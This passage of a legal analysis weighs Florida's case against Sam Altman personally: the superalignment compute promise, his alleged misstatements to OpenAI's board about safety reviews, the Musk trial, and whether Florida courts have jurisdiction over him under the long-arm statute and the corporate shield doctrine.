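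Kahn had investigated the promise for *Fortune* two years earlier, using half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. He dated the announcement to July 2023, not 2022. OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years," which was less than 20% of whatever it might own later. The company never told the team how it would spread this over the four years. One source said the promise could have meant 5% a year, or even "1% or 2%" for three years with most of it in the fourth. The low figure in that article was therefore one possible reading of the promise, not a measurement of what the team received. The *New Yorker* may have had better information, but Florida would need the company's allocation records to prove its number.

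All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%, and Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had been "struggling for compute." One source thought the problem began when the team was formed, while others said it worsened after November 2023. Kahn did not report that Altman turned down any request. The sources said that the vice president of research, Bob McGrew, told the team its requests for extra chips had failed, and that Murati was among those who made the decisions.

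Leike could testify to the shortage from his own experience. Florida also quotes an email in which he warned the board that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first, with "alignment and safety coming third." The email would be good evidence that the company had been warned, but weaker evidence against Altman, because the state doesn't allege that he read it.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After Leike's resignation, Altman wrote that "we have a lot more to do," according to Tech Justice Law Project, and he and Brockman promised to "keep elevating our safety work." They did not address the 20% in the passages quoted.

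Even a clearly broken promise would have little direct connection to the harms in this lawsuit, because the superalignment team studied AI systems that did not yet exist and was not responsible for how ChatGPT talked to teenagers. The promise is more useful to Florida as an example of a public safety commitment that OpenAI failed to keep.

### What Altman told colleagues about safety reviews

In paragraph 144, the Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman assured directors at a December 2022 board meeting that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to release. According to the complaint, the directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of those features. Altman also allegedly failed to mention that the company had released a product without completing a required safety review. The complaint cites no source for this paragraph.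 The directors who attended would be firsthand witnesses, and the minutes and the panel's records should show what Altman told them and whether it was accurate.

In paragraph 145, Florida alleges that Altman told OpenAI's president in 2023 that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. When someone asked the general counsel about it, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression." Florida again relies on the *New Yorker*, though it could have cited sworn testimony about what appears to be the same episode.

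In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

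This is probably the best evidence anyone has produced that Altman was dishonest about safety, but it has limits. Murati was the technology chief, not the president, so either Altman told two people the same thing or Florida named the wrong executive. She can describe what Altman told her, but only Kwon and his staff can establish what legal advice they had given, and OpenAI might argue that it is confidential. Altman could also say that he misunderstood Kwon, whose reported confusion is consistent with either a mistake or a lie. And a conversation about a 2023 release cannot have concerned the final review of GPT-4o.

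A former OpenAI employee named Campbell helped both sides when she testified about the same safety board. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model in question had not posed a huge risk, but that the company needed to set up reliable procedures before its technology became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion," OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company.

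### Deceiving a board and deceiving consumers

Murati's testimony and the December 2022 allegation both concern what Altman told people inside OpenAI, not what he told ChatGPT's users. Lying to the board is serious, because directors cannot supervise a chief executive who misleads them. But even if Altman did falsely tell the board that a safety panel had approved a feature, a parent in Highlands County who signed up for ChatGPT the following year would never have heard this and could not have relied on it.

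Florida could connect Altman's internal statements to the consumer protection counts by finding a public statement that was misleading given the same facts. If OpenAI had told customers that every feature of GPT-4 had passed an internal review, for example, proof that Altman knew otherwise would be very damaging. The internal statements might also help show what he knew, which matters under those counts, because someone who pretends a review took place presumably knows it should have. Florida does not make that connection in paragraphs 144 and 145, where it presents the episodes as further evidence of bad management.

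### Musk's trial and its outcome

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The dispute was not about the safety of ChatGPT. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility by citing testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner, a former director, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Murati testified that Altman "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever said he had thought about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted.

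On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before the jurors considered its merits (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

OpenAI won the case, but the jury did not decide whether Altman was honest, so he can't fairly present the result as a vindication of his character. Musk's witnesses also established nothing that binds a Florida court. However, Florida can use the trial transcripts to identify people with firsthand knowledge, who will now find it harder to change their accounts. The state filed its complaint two weeks after the verdict and quoted testimony from the trial, but did not mention that OpenAI had won.

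### What Altman said in public

The dispute over Altman's public remarks is about what he meant and whether he misled anyone. In paragraph 58, the state quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." He was describing the model's ability, not its safety, and he said this in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine's death, so it cannot have influenced Adam. The claim could matter to someone who later trusted ChatGPT with a tax return or a medical question, and OpenAI's own tests would help show how far it was from the truth.

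Paragraph 170 concerns an interview at the TED conference on April 11, 2025, the day Adam died. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman recommended learning from the release of products "rather than using safety guardrails." That phrase is the state's, and nothing Florida quotes from Altman rejects guardrails. He said that people learn to build safe systems through an "iterative process of deploying them to the world" while "the stakes are relatively low." In other words, he was arguing that gradual release makes AI safer because developers can see what goes wrong before the technology becomes more powerful. Florida replies in paragraph 171 that the stakes for Floridians were already high.

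Edelson PC had quoted more of the interview, including Altman's acknowledgment that "the stakes increase and there are big challenges" and his description of the purpose of early release as "getting feedback." Florida cut both phrases. The longer version makes him sound less careless, but it also contains a remark the state could have used. When asked about safety researchers who had resigned, Altman answered, "I would really point to our track record," which is closer to an assurance about the safety of OpenAI's products than anything Florida quotes from him. The coincidence of dates proves nothing, since Altman could not have known what was happening to Adam that day.

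### What Altman knew about the danger

Florida argues that Altman released ChatGPT knowing that AI was dangerous, and it quotes him as evidence. In a 2015 blog post, he wrote that a superhuman machine might destroy humanity without being evil, because people were in the way of some other goal (paragraph 135). In an interview the same year, he said, "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Paragraph 157 also includes his warnings about AI that could design biological pathogens or break into computer systems, and his remarks about the guns, gold and gas masks he kept in case of disaster. In paragraph 268, the state relies on such statements to allege that he knew of ChatGPT's "potential to cause harm," including human extinction.

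In most of these quotations, Altman was speculating about future machines rather than the harms at issue in the lawsuit, and in 2015 ChatGPT was still about seven years away. Someone can believe that a superintelligent system might one day kill everyone without knowing that a chatbot is helping a teenager plan his death. A jury might dislike a man who prepares an escape for himself while selling a product he fears, but the quotations do not show that he knew about suicide, dependency or bad medical advice.

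OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" comes much closer to the harms in the case. It says that the model might produce "undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes" when users gave it unsafe instructions. Florida quotes this in paragraph 161 and argues that the defendants had known of the problem for years. Altman very likely knew about such a widely reported limitation of his company's main product. But OpenAI published the warning, so the report could also help the defendants show that they had not hidden the risk.

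Internal reports of harm to users would be the most useful evidence, if Florida could show they reached Altman. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Those flags might establish what OpenAI's software detected, but they are evidence of what Altman knew only if someone told him about cases like Adam's or sent him figures on how common they were. Florida does not allege that anyone told him about such cases or sent him such figures.

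### Altman's history, including his firing in 2023

The longest part of the case against Altman personally, paragraphs 126 to 156, is largely a critical biography. It begins with Loopt, his first start-up, where employees twice tried to remove him over what they called deceptive and chaotic behavior. Florida also recounts a dispute over whether Loopt had about 500 daily users or 100 times as many when he sold it. The state cites a Reuters article for the sale but dates the article to 2010, though the sale took place in 2012.

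The complaint next alleges that partners at Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, asked Altman to resign as president in 2019 because he had put OpenAI and other projects ahead of his job. It quotes Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, as telling colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." The complaint leaves out Graham's much friendlier public account from 2024, in which he wrote that Y Combinator had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

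Paragraph 138 is more relevant because it concerns a safety commitment. Florida alleges that Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, persuaded Altman to accept a list of safety demands before Microsoft invested in 2019. It says one important provision disappeared as the deal was closing, and Altman then denied that it had ever existed. Florida cites no source, but drafts of the agreement could settle the matter. Amodei would be a firsthand witness but not a neutral one, because he later founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

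On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Florida quotes the board as concluding that he was "not candid in his communications with the board." The Raine complaint quotes the board more fully, and its wording is milder: "not consistently candid." The board acted after Sutskever sent directors several memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Sutskever confirmed the memos in a 2025 deposition but testified that much of their material came from Murati. The memos are therefore often secondhand evidence of what Altman did, though they are direct evidence of what Sutskever believed.

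Toner later said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it outright. Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave the testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" that Florida quotes in paragraph 149. Both women dealt with Altman directly, but they also lost their board seats when he returned (Fortune, 2026), so his lawyers would suggest that they hold a grudge. Florida also alleges that Altman told directors who confronted him, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as an admission that he would keep lying, but the words are ambiguous.

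Altman returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave with him. The new board commissioned an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety. This finding is the company's strongest answer to this part of the complaint, but it would be more persuasive if OpenAI had published the evidence behind it. Florida alleges in paragraph 155, citing the *New Yorker*, that the investigators never wrote a report. It also alleges that Altman said the new directors had received oral briefings, and that a person with direct knowledge called this claim "an absolute, outright lie."

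The episode took place six months before the GPT-4o launch, so it cannot show what happened in May 2024. Edelson PC argues that it explains why nobody stopped Altman then, because he had chosen new directors who shared his wish to move quickly. The new board's minutes for April and May 2024 would show whether it discussed GPT-4o's testing.

### The evidence behind each allegation

| Allegation (paragraphs) | Evidence so far | Reply | What would settle it |
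|---|---|---|---|
| Altman controlled ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose its features (15, 28, 42) | Florida cites none | General denial in the Raine case | Launch approvals, notes of product meetings, Altman's messages |
| The defendants moved GPT-4o's launch ahead of Google's (163) | Florida cites none; Edelson PC blames Altman, also without a source | General denial in the Raine case | Launch plans and executives' messages from spring 2024 |
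| OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week (164, 166) | *Washington Post* article in the Sun Journal, with confirmation from the preparedness team | A week was enough, and the team had a backup plan | Test records and testimony from the preparedness team |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time (165, 254) | Florida cites none; the claim appeared earlier in the Raine complaint | General denial in the Raine case | A written request for delay and his answer; testimony from the staff, Murati and Altman |
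| The superalignment team got 1% to 2% of computing power, not 20% (139, 140) | *New Yorker*; Kahn confirms a large shortfall but not the figure | Altman said there was "a lot more to do" | Allocation records; testimony from Leike and McGrew |
| Altman misinformed the board about GPT-4's safety approvals (144) | Florida cites none | He testified generally that he is honest | Board minutes, the safety panel's records, testimony from directors |
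| Altman wrongly said lawyers had excused a model from review (145) | *New Yorker*; Murati's sworn testimony about an apparently identical episode | He testified generally that he is honest | Kwon's testimony and messages |
| Altman oversold GPT-5 and dismissed safety guardrails (58, 170) | His own public remarks | His fuller TED remarks defend gradual release as a way to improve safety | The full recordings; OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 |
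| Altman knew that ChatGPT was dangerous (135, 157, 161, 268) | His remarks about future AI; OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | OpenAI published the GPT-4 warning itself | Reports of harm to users that reached Altman |
| The board fired Altman for dishonesty (146 to 149) | The board's statement, Sutskever's deposition, remarks and testimony by former directors | WilmerHale blamed lost trust, not product safety | Sutskever's memos and WilmerHale's interview notes |

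## Whether a Florida court has power over Altman

Altman lives in California, so a Florida judge needs personal jurisdiction over him, meaning the power to bind him, before deciding whether he did anything wrong. Jurisdiction over OpenAI does not automatically extend to its chief executive. A court also needs jurisdiction for each claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in Florida's earlier suit against Meta. Florida would therefore have to establish jurisdiction for all nine counts against Altman.

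A Florida court's power over OpenAI is easier to establish than its power over Altman. In the Meta case, the judge held that a court in Florida could hear the FDUTPA claim against two companies based in California. She accepted that a website does not come under a state's power merely because people there can open it. But Florida had alleged that Meta tracked where its Florida users were, sold advertising aimed at them to businesses such as Walt Disney World, and told those businesses how many Florida users saw it. It also alleged that Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, had met small-business owners in Tampa Bay. The allegations about OpenAI's links to Florida are less detailed, but they include millions of users and millions of dollars in annual revenue, which is probably enough. Florida did not sue Sandberg or Zuckerberg in the Meta case, so the judge did not need to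 consider whether the company's links to the state also counted as theirs.

### The long-arm statute

Florida courts apply a two-step test from the state Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Venetian Salami Co. v. Parthenais*. The facts must first fit Florida's long-arm statute, section 48.193, which lists the acts that bring an out-of-state defendant under the power of Florida courts. The defendant must also have enough links to Florida, known as "minimum contacts," to satisfy the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. The appeals court in that case had treated the statute as sufficient by itself, according to vLex. The state Supreme Court overturned that decision, so a plaintiff must now succeed at both steps.

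One part of the statute allows suits over any claim against people whose activity in Florida is "substantial and not isolated." It is of little use against Altman because the Constitution normally limits such broad power over an individual to the state where he lives. Florida relies instead on section 48.193(1)(a), which lists nine kinds of act and allows only claims that arise from them. An appeals court enforced this limit against families who sued a summer camp over injuries in North Carolina, according to PastPaperHero's *Camp Illahee Invs., Inc. v. Blackman, 870 So. 2d 80*. The camp had promoted itself in Florida, but the injuries did not arise from the promotion. Similarly, a speech by Altman in Miami would not help the state unless its claims arose from the speech.

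In paragraph 21 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General invokes section 48.193(1)(a) "because Defendants have substantial contacts in Florida." That wording resembles a part of the statute that the state does not invoke, and it identifies none of the nine acts listed in section 48.193(1)(a). Altman's lawyers could object, but the state could fix the problem by amending the complaint, and three of the nine acts are plausible choices.

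| Act covered by the statute | Florida's likely argument | Altman's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on a business in Florida, personally or through an agent | He runs a business with millions of Florida users | The business is OpenAI's, and he is its agent rather than the reverse |
| Committing a tort, or civil wrong, within Florida | He approved deceptive and dangerous conduct that reached Floridians | He made any such decisions in California |
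| Causing injury in Florida by an act elsewhere, if the defendant sought business there or his products were in ordinary use there | People in Florida were killed or hurt after he released an unsafe product | OpenAI made and supplied ChatGPT, and claims for purely financial loss do not qualify |

The second possibility is the most promising because a person can commit a tort in Florida without going there. In *Wendt v. Horowitz* (2002), the state Supreme Court held that phone calls and written messages sent into Florida can be enough if the claim arises from them. In *Internet Solutions Corp. v. Marshall* (2010), it applied similar reasoning to an allegedly defamatory web post about a Florida company, once someone in Florida had read it. Florida could cite these cases over Altman's own public promotion of ChatGPT, such as his claim that GPT-5 was like a team of experts. But it would need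 evidence that Floridians saw the claim and that the harm it is suing over arose from it. The cases are less helpful for his alleged decision to release GPT-4o too soon, which was not a communication to anyone in Florida.

### What paragraph 28 has to do with Florida

The state makes its main case for jurisdiction over Altman in paragraph 28. In the first of the paragraph's four sentences, the only one that mentions Florida, the state alleges that he "actively and personally participated in creating, directing, delivering, or approving" unlawful conduct "that was delivered to and/or affected Florida and its citizens." The other three concern his decisions, the harm to "children and other users," his personal benefit and his general control, and another state could make the same allegations by changing only the state's name.

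Other parts of the complaint add little about Altman. The phrase "as used in Florida" in paragraph 15 describes where people use ChatGPT, not anything he did. The user numbers in paragraph 22, including tens of thousands of children under 13, also concern the product. In paragraph 29, the state refers to "Defendants' activities directed to Florida" without distinguishing Altman's from the company's. The state does not allege in any of these jurisdiction paragraphs that he traveled to Florida for OpenAI, approved a campaign aimed at Floridians, or received a warning about users there.

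In its case against Meta, Florida sued the company's Florida-incorporated subsidiary, Meta Payments, which shared its headquarters and leadership with the rest of Meta. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Meta Payments because the state had not explained how the subsidiary's own conduct contributed to the alleged violations. The ruling concerned whether the state had a valid claim, not jurisdiction, but Altman's lawyers could raise a similar objection to paragraph 28.

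### Sworn statements and the burden of proof

Under *Venetian Salami*, a plaintiff in Florida may plead jurisdiction by repeating the language of the long-arm statute, without adding facts. A motion to dismiss alone challenges only whether the complaint is legally adequate. A defendant who wants to dispute the facts, or argue that he lacks minimum contacts with Florida, must file an affidavit (a sworn statement). The burden then shifts to the plaintiff to support jurisdiction with sworn evidence.

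Altman's affidavit would be fairly easy to write if he has kept his work for OpenAI outside Florida. He could swear that he lives and works in California, that he acted only as an officer, and that he never singled out Florida in any decision about ChatGPT. Swearing that he did nothing wrong would not be enough, because the state Supreme Court held in *Acquadro v. Bergeron* (2003) that a general denial of the alleged wrong did not shift the burden to the plaintiff.

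Florida would have more trouble responding because the *New Yorker* article behind much of its case against Altman is not sworn evidence. Murati's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is sworn, but it concerns what Altman told her about a safety review in San Francisco. Florida's best option would be to request limited discovery on jurisdiction, which the state Supreme Court has permitted since *Gleneagle Ship Management Co. v. Leondakos* (1992). Florida could then seek messages in which Altman discussed Florida customers, schools, advertising or incidents.

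If the two sides' affidavits conflict on an important point and the judge can't reconcile them, the judge must hold a limited evidentiary hearing. Even so, these hearings can be long. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, described a case against several individual Canadian defendants in which the trial judge dismissed the complaint after "a lengthy evidentiary hearing" and numerous affidavits. But many of the factual disputes about Altman would not require a hearing. If a former employee swore that Altman overruled the safety staff and Altman swore that he did not, the judge could assume that the employee was right and still find that the event had no connection to Florida.

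Florida gave up a small advantage on this question when it got the case sent back to state court. When affidavits conflict in federal court, the judge draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) explained in the *Garcia* case against Character.AI. A state judge instead decides which account is true at a *Venetian Salami* hearing.

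### The corporate shield doctrine

Altman's strongest argument under the long-arm statute is Florida's corporate shield doctrine. Under this doctrine, acts that an officer performs outside Florida only on the company's behalf do not by themselves give the state's courts jurisdiction over him. The doctrine protects an officer from having to defend himself in Florida, but it does not determine whether he is liable.

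The leading case is *Doe v. Thompson* (1993). After an assault at a 7-Eleven in Florida, a woman sued the chain's owner and its chief executive, Jere Thompson, who worked in Texas. She blamed him for inadequate security. The Florida Supreme Court held that Florida courts had no power over Thompson because he had not personally done business or committed a tort in the state. It reasoned that people should not have to defend themselves in a state where their only relevant acts were for their employer's benefit. The court decided the case under Florida's long-arm statute and did not need to reach the constitutional question, according to PastPaperHero's *Doe v. Thompson, 620 So. 2d 1004 (Fla. 1993)*.

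*Doe* is similar enough to Florida's case against Altman to be a problem for the state. In both, a plaintiff blames a chief executive for company-wide safety decisions that he made in another state and that allegedly led to violence in Florida. The state would argue that Thompson merely held the top job, while Altman "personally" selected features and overruled staff. That distinction should help Florida on liability, but it is less persuasive on jurisdiction because the doctrine also covers an officer's own acts if he did them elsewhere for the company. Florida may have alleged that Altman "personally and directly benefited" to answer this point, but paragraph 28 does not identify the benefit, and Altman received no shares in OpenAI's restructuring.

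The Florida Supreme Court narrowed the corporate shield doctrine in *Kitroser v. Hurt* (2012), a wrongful death case over a road accident. It held that employees from other states could not rely on it when sued over negligent acts they allegedly committed while physically in Florida, even if they were working at the time. The decision would matter if Altman had, for example, approved a safety shortcut during a trip to Florida, but the state alleges nothing of that kind.

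### The exception for intentional misconduct

In *Doe*, the court also noted that an officer who commits fraud or other intentional misconduct may lose the shield. Florida needs this exception more than it needs *Kitroser*, because the exception doesn't depend on where Altman was.

Much of the complaint does not fit the exception well. The negligence and strict liability counts do not depend on intent. Gross negligence comes closer, but a person can disregard a danger without intending to harm or deceive anyone. Count III, the deception count, is the state's best candidate. But a company can violate FDUTPA without intending to deceive, so the state would still have to point to facts showing that Altman knew particular statements were false.

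Florida left Altman out of Count IX, the fraud count, which probably makes it harder for the state to rely on the exception, though no judge has ruled on the point. Altman's lawyers could argue that Florida considered who had committed fraud, named five companies and left him out. Florida could answer that the exception depends on what an officer did, not the title of a count, and that paragraph 7 of its complaint calls his conduct "reckless and willful." That answer is reasonable if the state can connect him to a specific lie. The only promotional statement it quotes from him about ChatGPT's abilities is the remark about Ph.D.-level experts, which his lawyers would call an exaggeration.

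Even if Altman lost the shield, the state would still have to show that the long-arm statute covers his conduct and that he has minimum contacts with Florida. Judge Tjoflat of the Eleventh Circuit wrote an opinion upholding the dismissal of a suit for fraud and breach of contract over a hotel project in Saint Maarten. The plaintiff was a Florida company, but the defendants did no business in Florida, and the suit met neither requirement.

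### The constitutional test

At the second step, the judge considers whether the defendant deliberately directed his activities at Florida, whether the claim arises from or relates to those activities, and whether it would be fair to make him defend the case there. According to the Eleventh Circuit (2006), a trial judge in a FDUTPA suit involving two foreign companies found the long-arm statute satisfied but dismissed the case because the companies lacked minimum contacts.

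*Calder v. Jones* (1984) is the most helpful US Supreme Court case for Florida because it involved individuals. The actress Shirley Jones sued the *National Enquirer*, its editor and one of its reporters in California over an article that the men had prepared in Florida. The men argued that they did not control where their employer sold the newspaper. The Court held that being employees did not protect them, so Florida's corporate shield is a state rule and not a constitutional right. But the Court refused to treat the newspaper's contacts with California as theirs. It allowed the suit because they had intentionally aimed the article at California. They used Californian sources to write about a woman who lived and worked there, and they knew it would hurt her there.

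Courts have turned *Calder* into a three-part "effects test", which requires that the defendant committed an intentional tort, aimed it at the state, and caused harm that he should have expected there. The first part would exclude the negligence and strict liability counts, which would fall under the ordinary minimum contacts test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doubted that the effects test suited even Florida's consumer protection claim against Meta, though it did not need to decide. The second part is the biggest obstacle to jurisdiction over Altman. He surely knew that millions of Floridians used ChatGPT, but there is no sign that he aimed any decision at them in particular.

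In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that knowing where harm will fall does not by itself give that state's courts power over a defendant. A police officer at Atlanta's airport had seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers, who sued him in Nevada because they felt the loss there. The Court unanimously held that Nevada had no power over him, since he had done nothing there and the plaintiffs were his only connection to the state. Florida could reply that Altman led a business that served customers in the state every day, while the officer had dealt with only two travelers. But that business was OpenAI's, and *Calder* requires a court to assess each defendant's contacts individually.

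The same difficulty limits *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), which otherwise supports Florida's case. The Supreme Court held that Ford could be sued in Montana over a crash there, even though it had first sold the car elsewhere, because it regularly marketed that kind of vehicle in the state. OpenAI serves Florida in much the same way. But the plaintiffs in *Ford* sued the manufacturer, not the executive who approved the car's design. The Court also left open how to treat internet sales, mentioning a retired man in Maine who carves duck decoys and sells them online. Altman would gain little from that reservation, because OpenAI's business in Florida is much larger than a hobbyist's.

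The 2019 ruling against the Sacklers rested on their alleged personal involvement in sales aimed at Massachusetts. For a stronger case, Florida would need to allege similar involvement by Altman, such as approving a deal with Florida schools or responding to a warning about a user there. On the present complaint, he would probably win on jurisdiction under *Doe* alone, and he also has a good constitutional argument.

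Florida can fairly object that this makes it hard for a state to use its own courts to hold the head of a national internet company accountable. The state also has a strong interest in protecting its consumers, and Altman can afford to travel. Those points bear on whether a suit would be fair, but they can't make up for the lack of a connection between Altman and Florida. A dismissal on this ground would not decide whether he did anything wrong, and the state could still try to sue him in California.

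### Zuckerberg's dismissal in New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta and Zuckerberg in December 2023, alleging that the company failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. On May 30, 2024, Judge Bryan Biedscheid dismissed Zuckerberg but allowed the case against Meta to continue. Montoya Bryan (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's request to be dropped from a lawsuit that alleges Meta* that the state had not persuaded the judge to keep Zuckerberg as a defendant, though the judge said the evidence might change that. According to another version of Montoya Bryan's story, the dismissal was without prejudice, so Torrez could try again.

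The news reports do not give the judge's legal ground. Jurisdiction is a good guess, because Meta's lawyers argued at the hearing that the company had not specifically directed its activities at New Mexico. But the judge could also have decided that the state had alleged too little against Zuckerberg personally. Either ground would be discouraging for Florida, because Zuckerberg was a founder who still ran his company, and New Mexico accused that company of harming children through a product he oversaw. However, a New Mexico trial judge's ruling does not bind Florida's courts.

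In March 2026 a jury found for Torrez, deciding that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer law 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which the judge issued in August after a second trial on public nuisance, list Meta as the only defendant. Zuckerberg evidently never became a defendant again, despite the judge's comment about new evidence. The court had rejected Meta's own challenge to jurisdiction in June 2024, finding that the company operated its services in New Mexico, where it also had a data center and about 195,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 17.

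### Character.AI's founders in Florida

In May 2025, a federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, from Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide, but it postponed deciding whether it had jurisdiction over them. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers worked on Garcia's case, overstated the ruling when it described the founders as subject to the court's jurisdiction "due to their personal involvement in the product."

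Garcia had conceded that neither the long-arm statute nor the Constitution gave the court direct power over the founders. She relied on the alter-ego exception, which lets a court treat a company's presence in Florida as its shareholder's if the two were not really separate. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that she would have to show that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse injured her. Merely owning and controlling a company is not enough.

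The judge found allegations that "conceivably could support" this theory. Garcia alleged that the founders had personally coded and designed much of the model, formed the company to avoid Google's safety rules, and then returned to Google in a deal that left the company a shell. The founders' affidavits had not addressed the theory, and they said they had not realized she was relying on it. The judge denied their motion without prejudice, gave Garcia 90 days for discovery on jurisdiction, and let them refile afterward.

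Shazeer renewed his motion, and Garcia filed her opposition that September (Garcia, 2025, written testimony to a Senate committee). She argued that the founders knew of the danger, dominated the company's management and took an active part in the misconduct, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). Press coverage reports no decision on the renewed challenge, and the settlement ended the case. The founders had also contested jurisdiction in a separate suit in Texas. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) quoted Shazeer as arguing that the plaintiffs had shown no connection between him, the state and the facts of the case.

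Florida can use *Garcia* to ask for discovery before a judge dismisses Altman from the case. It would have trouble using Garcia's alter-ego theory, because it does not accuse Altman of using OpenAI as a shell, and the alter-ego exception applies to shareholders. Garcia's concession is also unhelpful to Florida. Her lawyers had made allegations much like the state's, that the founders personally designed and directed a chatbot that reached a Florida teenager, but they did not defend the direct route to jurisdiction that Florida now depends on.

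### Whether Altman has objected

Altman is not known to have moved to dismiss Florida's case for lack of personal jurisdiction. Under Florida's rules, he waives that objection if he leaves it out of his first motion or answer. He did not waive it by joining OpenAI in removing the case to federal court.

The earlier private suits offer little guidance. Most plaintiffs sued Altman in California, where the courts have power over him because he lives there. The Florida State University suits in Tallahassee raise the same jurisdictional problem as the state's case, but the arguments Law360 reported from OpenAI's motion there concern the merits, so it is unclear from that report whether Altman separately challenged jurisdiction.

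The state's request for a temporary injunction may require the court to decide whether it has jurisdiction over Altman, because the judge can't bind him as a defendant without it. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If Altman contests jurisdiction, any appeal from the ruling would go to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal, which covers Highlands County.

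## The negligence, product liability and nuisance counts

If a Florida court finds that it has jurisdiction over Altman, the state must show that he personally committed a wrong. Five of the nine counts against him rest on common law: negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict product liability, and public nuisance. The only specific act the state alleges in support of these counts is his decision to release GPT-4o without enough safety testing. How far that decision can support these counts depends on a rule that Florida judges developed largely in cases about small businesses.

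### The personal participation rule

An officer is liable for wrongs that he personally committed, directed or took part in, even if he was doing his job at the time, but not for the company's wrongs merely because he held the office. In *Orlovsky v. Solid Surf, Inc.* (1981), a customer accused Robert Spence, the managing officer of a skateboard park, of renting out defective equipment and taking no precautions against injuries. The trial judge dismissed Spence from the case, but Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reinstated him as a defendant. The court reasoned that otherwise an officer could do serious harm and leave the injured person to sue a company that might have no money.

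Two cases show when a corporate officer can be personally liable for negligence. In 1987 a rolling tire hit a 12-year-old boy who was playing in a tire shop. His parents alleged that the shop's president, John Peeler, had let the boy play there for months, often in front of him, without a warning. In *McElveen ex rel. McElveen v. Peeler* (1989), the Florida First District Court of Appeal allowed them to sue Peeler himself because he allegedly saw the danger and let it continue. The court contrasted him with the Sheffields, officers of an oil company that operated a gas station and store where an armed robber killed an employee. The Sheffields were not liable because they had no personal part in what happened at the store.

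The court in *McElveen* adopted four requirements for holding an officer liable. The company must owe the injured person a duty of care, and it must have delegated that duty to the officer. The officer must have breached it through personal fault, and the breach must have caused the injury. An officer's "general administrative responsibility" for some part of the business is not enough. A dissenting judge, whose view would be better for Altman, argued that any duty to keep the boy out belonged to the company, and that Peeler would be liable only if he had rolled the tire himself.

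The same court applied the requirements generously in *Lavetta and Frank White, her husband v. Wal-Mart Store, Inc* (2005). Lavetta White slipped and fell in a Wal-Mart, and the trial judge decided that the store's manager, Mike Gregg, owed her no duty. The appeals court disagreed, finding it enough to survive a motion to dismiss that the Whites had alleged Gregg was directly responsible for certain tasks and carelessly failed to do them, causing White's fall. But the court repeated that an officer must be "actively negligent."

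These claims are harder to prove than to plead. In restating the rule, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2022) cited an earlier case in which an officer won without a trial because nobody had produced competent evidence that she did anything wrong. A trial judge in Highlands County must follow all these decisions unless Florida's appeals courts disagree with one another.

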